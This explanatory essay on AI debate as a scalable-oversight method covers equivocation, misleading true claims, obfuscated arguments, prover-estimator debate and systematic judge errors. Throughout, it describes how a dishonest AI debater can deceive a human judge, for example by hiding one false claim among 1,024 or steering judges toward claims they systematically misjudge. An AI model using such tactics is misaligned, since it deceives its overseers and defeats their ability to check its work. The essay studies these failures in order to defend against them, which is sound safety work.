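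Arguments about wording can use up the time and attention the judge needs for the subject itself, and a dishonest debater may even prefer them. De Wynter and Yuan saw a mild form of this problem when they first gave their model DE's original rules. The model sometimes challenged the user's statements point by point, so they had to limit its questions to make the conversation more natural. Kenton and colleagues' critic also learned to quibble about wording.

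A stricter requirement for requesting definitions would stop many of these quarrels. The rules could require anyone who wants a term defined to name two steps of the argument that seem to need different meanings of it. The friend can do this for "safe" in one sentence, while a critic who only wants to delay would struggle to do it for "grass". The debaters could also settle the wording out of the judge's sight and show only the result.

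Even then, the amount of work varies by subject. The spray argument depends on one everyday word. The iceberg argument may need fixed definitions of "the iceberg", "displacement" and "weight", and a judge new to these ideas has to remember all three while following the physics.

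## How a consistent debater can still mislead

A debater that defines every important word in writing and never departs from those definitions isn't equivocating, but it can still lead a judge to the wrong answer. More definitions won't help in such cases, so anyone running a debate needs to be able to distinguish these cases from claim shifting.

### True claims that point the wrong way

In OpenAI's 2019 debates, dishonest debaters sometimes won by breaking a problem down in the wrong way. The garden-spray seller could do this even after agreeing that "safe" means the spray doesn't make dogs ill. The seller makes three claims:

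1. Nothing in the spray is on the vets' list of garden chemicals that dogs mustn't eat.
2. In a trial, dogs that ate treated grass stayed healthy.
3. Most garden products that make dogs ill do so because the dogs eat them.

Suppose all three claims are true, but dogs absorb this spray through their paws. In a recursive debate, the shopper's friend has to pick one claim for the next round, and the seller can defend whichever the friend picks.

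Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of misleading implications. Their solution is to give the friend another option, which is to debate which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in this round. They call this a meta-debate. The friend can now point out that all three claims are about eating the grass, while the dog will be walking on it. The next round is about whether that difference matters, and the seller can't win it by proving the three claims again.

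Under the revised rules, debaters also argue about which of two answers to a question is better, rather than whether a statement is true. "The King of France is bald" isn't clearly true or false, because France has no king, and debaters could spend a round arguing about how to classify it. If the question is instead "Is the King of France bald?", then "France has no king" is a better answer than "yes".

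A meta-debate helps only if the honest debater knows what is missing. If the friend has never heard of dogs absorbing chemicals through their paws, the three claims look like good support. The judge also has to weigh several claims together, which is harder than checking one. Barnes and Christiano don't report how often meta-debates exposed a misleading argument.

Longer documents offer more room for this tactic. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might one day argue that an AI agent doing research inside the company is safe. In their plan, the developer uses debate to check the agent's finished papers for untrue claims. They acknowledge that true but subtly misleading claims might get through, and they expect that debating the agent's individual actions as it prepares a paper would only partly solve this.

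An observer can tell a misleading framework from claim shifting by replacing each important word with its definition. If the seller has shifted claims, at least one line becomes false or stops supporting the next. Here, the three claims stay true and keep the same meaning, so the judge needs a new fact, about paws, to see what is wrong. Writing out the unstated step can also help, because the friend can then directly challenge the claim that "if eating the grass is harmless, walking on it is harmless."

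### An error that neither side can find

Now suppose that both debaters have seen reliable records of dogs falling ill from the spray, but neither knows the chemistry. The seller still wants to defend F, the false claim that the spray doesn't make dogs ill. The seller picks another claim, A, that seems equally likely to be true or false, such as that the active ingredient breaks down within an hour. The argument is:

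1. A is true.
2. If A is true, F is true.

F is false, so one of these claims must be false, but the friend has no idea which. It is claim 2 if the ingredient breaks down within an hour, and claim 1 otherwise.

The seller can hide the error further by splitting each claim with two more statements, B and C, that also seem as likely to be true as false. In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.

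- **1.1:** If B, then A.
- **1.2:** If claim 1.1 is true, then A.
- **2.1:** If C, then claim 2.
- **2.2:** If claim 2.1 is true, then claim 2.

| Is A true? | What else decides it | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | 1.1 |
| No | B is false | 1.2 |
| Yes | C is true | 2.1 |
| Yes | C is false | 2.2 |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A friend who challenges one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the error, even though every word has kept the same meaning throughout.

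This is an obfuscated argument. The logical version comes from Barnes and Christiano, who also give a method for building one in ordinary language. The dishonest debater looks for a relevant claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it supports their answer, then defend each of these two points in the same way. Eventually they either end up defending something true or have made enough false assumptions that the wrong answer is easy to support.

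Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. Their examples include the iceberg puzzle, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the errors without examining every claim, because even at the first few splits it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

Judges can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. When the researchers mapped an honest argument, they had about 30 claims before they were halfway through. Among the claims at the bottom, the debaters disagreed most about one that one debater was almost 100% sure of and the other was 96% sure of. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

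Small doubts add up. If an argument has 25 independent steps and all must hold, a judge who is 96% sure of each step can be only 36% sure of the conclusion. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would need to be about 99.6% sure of each step. A dishonest debater can therefore attack a correct argument by insisting that it probably contains a mistake somewhere.

These examples are good evidence that people can construct obfuscated arguments, but they don't show how often such arguments win. A reader asked in the post's comments whether other experts had tried to find the errors. The team hadn't tested this systematically, according to the reply, so another expert might have spotted some of them.

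### Why more questions don't help

Cross-examination can reveal what a debater meant, but the seller isn't hiding what it meant. Separate copies of the seller would all define "breaks down" the same way and honestly answer that each step is probably true, so questioning even a thousand of them wouldn't tell the friend anything about the chemistry.

The theoretical case for cross-examination doesn't help here, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. For debaters with realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can only trust answers in a much smaller class, MA. These answers have proofs short enough for a debater to write out in full and for a judge to check using some random choices, so the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments.

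Sometimes the honest debater can explain why an argument is suspicious without finding the error. RSA-2048 is a very large number that a quick test shows isn't prime, but the test doesn't find its factors. A dishonest debater might claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can't say which claim is false, but can explain that finding factors is far harder than checking the test, so the failure to find a factor shouldn't reassure anyone. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice. In physics, however, the honest debater may only have a feeling, based on experience, that the other side is approaching the problem in a messy way, and a judge has little reason to trust that feeling.

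An observer could tell an obfuscated argument from claim shifting by asking the honest debater how likely each step is to be wrong, then asking again with the definitions held constant. If the debater's doubt then concentrates on one step, the wording was hiding the error. If the debater still rejects the conclusion but doubts every step about equally, the argument may be obfuscated. A more capable debater might still find the error, so it is worth trying one before concluding that nobody can.

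### Putting probabilities on the steps

The 2020 rules already let debaters express doubt, but picking the more accurate debater would reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says so, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater will look more accurate 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano propose a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true but about 5.3 lower when it is false, so the honest debater does better on average.

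Better scoring still doesn't help the judge tell an obfuscated argument from a sound one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose new rules that don't require anyone to find the error. The debaters have different jobs. The prover, Alice, makes the argument, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
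2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the debaters work out what this implies for the original claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
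5. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong, and the debate continues from step 2.
6. When a claim is simple enough, a human judges it. Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow each round so that an honest Alice can recover earlier losses when Bob's errors are finally revealed. Alice also receives a small reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer, which gives her a reason to answer correctly.

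Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, and each part into ten subclaims. One of the 100 subclaims is false, but nobody knows which. Bob says that exactly one of the ten parts is false and gives each a 10% chance of being false. When Alice picks a part, he gives each of its ten subclaims a 1% chance of being false.

If Alice bets that Bob is too doubtful about the last claim, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to pick the false claim himself and lost 99 times out of 100.

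Bob's job is this easy only because the example is so regular. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob can compute probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth on average, without vastly more effort than she uses. But their bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also uses the correct answers to construct Bob's strategy. Developers won't have those answers, so they would have to hope that training finds a good enough strategy.

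### What stability requires

An honest Alice can count on winning only if she can solve the subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. This gives ρ = 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong. An argument with 20 steps that must all hold has ρ = 20.

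Bob can exploit an unstable argument. Suppose all 20 steps of the argument are true, but Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each step a 5% chance of being false. He has completely rejected a true conclusion, yet Alice can't find a step where he is wrong by more than five percentage points.

The rules therefore reject some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because an honest Bob can still beat an unstable false argument, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. They suggest using proofs that a computer can check for mathematical claims, and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Three researchers who later joined the paper found an error in the original definition of stability that undermined the main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

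Stability also affects how many debates training requires. Developers may need around ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds, or about 1,000 debates when ρ = 4 and there are five rounds. Li and colleagues explain that checking every claim at the bottom of an argument takes qᵈ judgements, or 100,000 if each claim has ten parts and there are five levels.

Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent equivocation. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims, and that judges who see only the final claim might not notice. Suppose Alice says that the spray is safe, and that if it is safe, the dog can go out, but she uses "safe" in a different sense in each claim. If Bob gives both claims a high probability, he accepts the false conclusion. If he gives either a low probability, Alice can defend that claim on its favourable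 reading, and Bob loses most of the stake if the judge accepts it. Alice has to supply the final evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, but this doesn't pin down the meaning of the subclaims above it. Buhl and colleagues hope that future rules will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination, which addresses this problem.

The one published attempt to train models this way, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), went badly. It used small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to debate questions about long passages, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% in the main experiment, and the prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

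Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, but they say their results don't refute the theory. They used short debates and didn't measure obfuscation. Their models were far weaker than current ones, and researchers can't use a model that can't break down a claim sensibly to test whether the rules reward honest arguments. The experiment shows the method isn't easy to get working, but provides almost no evidence about whether it would stop a capable dishonest debater.

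### When the judge is wrong

All these methods eventually rely on someone judging a simple claim correctly. Suppose the seller says, "A spray made only from plants can't make a dog ill." Both sides agree on what every word means, but the claim is false because some plants are poisonous to dogs. A judge who believes natural products are harmless may accept it anyway.

Narrowing a debate to a single claim makes such errors more dangerous. If a judge is wrong about 2% of simple claims, an argument with 100 independent simple claims has an 87% chance of containing at least one that the judge gets wrong, and a dishonest debater may need only one. In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses which claim to debate next, so Bob would learn to predict what the judge will say instead of what is true.

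Buhl and colleagues' safety argument depends on "good human input", the assumption that judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that debates reach. An AI model would stand in for the human judges, so a developer would have to show both that people's systematic errors are limited and that the model imitates people accurately.

They suggest holding trial debates and comparing judges' verdicts with known answers in subjects such as mathematics. But judges who do well in mathematics may do badly elsewhere, people may have biases that nobody has thought to test for, and it is unclear what error rate would be low enough. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish. They hope that moral and emotional biases will matter less in AI research than in other fields. But in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl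 and colleagues (2026) argue that research on making AI safe involves many tasks without clear standards, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They warn that this could lead to convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way to tolerate some of these errors. Bob may overrule the judge on a small fraction ε of questions, so Alice wins only if her argument would still succeed with that many wrong verdicts. A copy of Bob, saved at the start and reset after each question, decides which verdicts to overrule. The organisers test this copy on sample questions to make sure it doesn't overrule too many.

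A reader pointed out a gap in the proposal, using an example from computer science. Questions about one garden spray are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could overrule every verdict about it and still stay within his limit. Even a correct argument about the spray would then fail. Measuring the fraction only on questions that debates reach might prevent this, but nobody knows in advance how often people are wrong about those questions.

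Another reader asked how anyone could choose ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that developers could sometimes pay for slower, more expert judgements to compare with the ordinary ones. They could also raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it slightly. This second method finds roughly the largest ε that still allows progress, but it doesn't show whether that value is cautious enough.

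A 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, addresses this problem. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argues that varied panels of judges might reduce the risk, although majority voting fails if the judges share a bias. It also stresses that judges must stay reliable on even the worst claims a debater could steer them towards. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments don't test this, because they assigned the debaters fixed statements to defend.

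To distinguish a judge's error from claim shifting, an observer could show the disputed claim to new judges, with every term defined and without the debate. If the new judges get it right, the original wording or the debate probably caused the mistake. If most of them still believe that plant-based sprays can't hurt dogs, they need better information about plants, not another definition of "safe". This test works only when the observer knows the right answer. Otherwise, disagreement between judges who have the same definitions is a useful warning, but agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a false belief.
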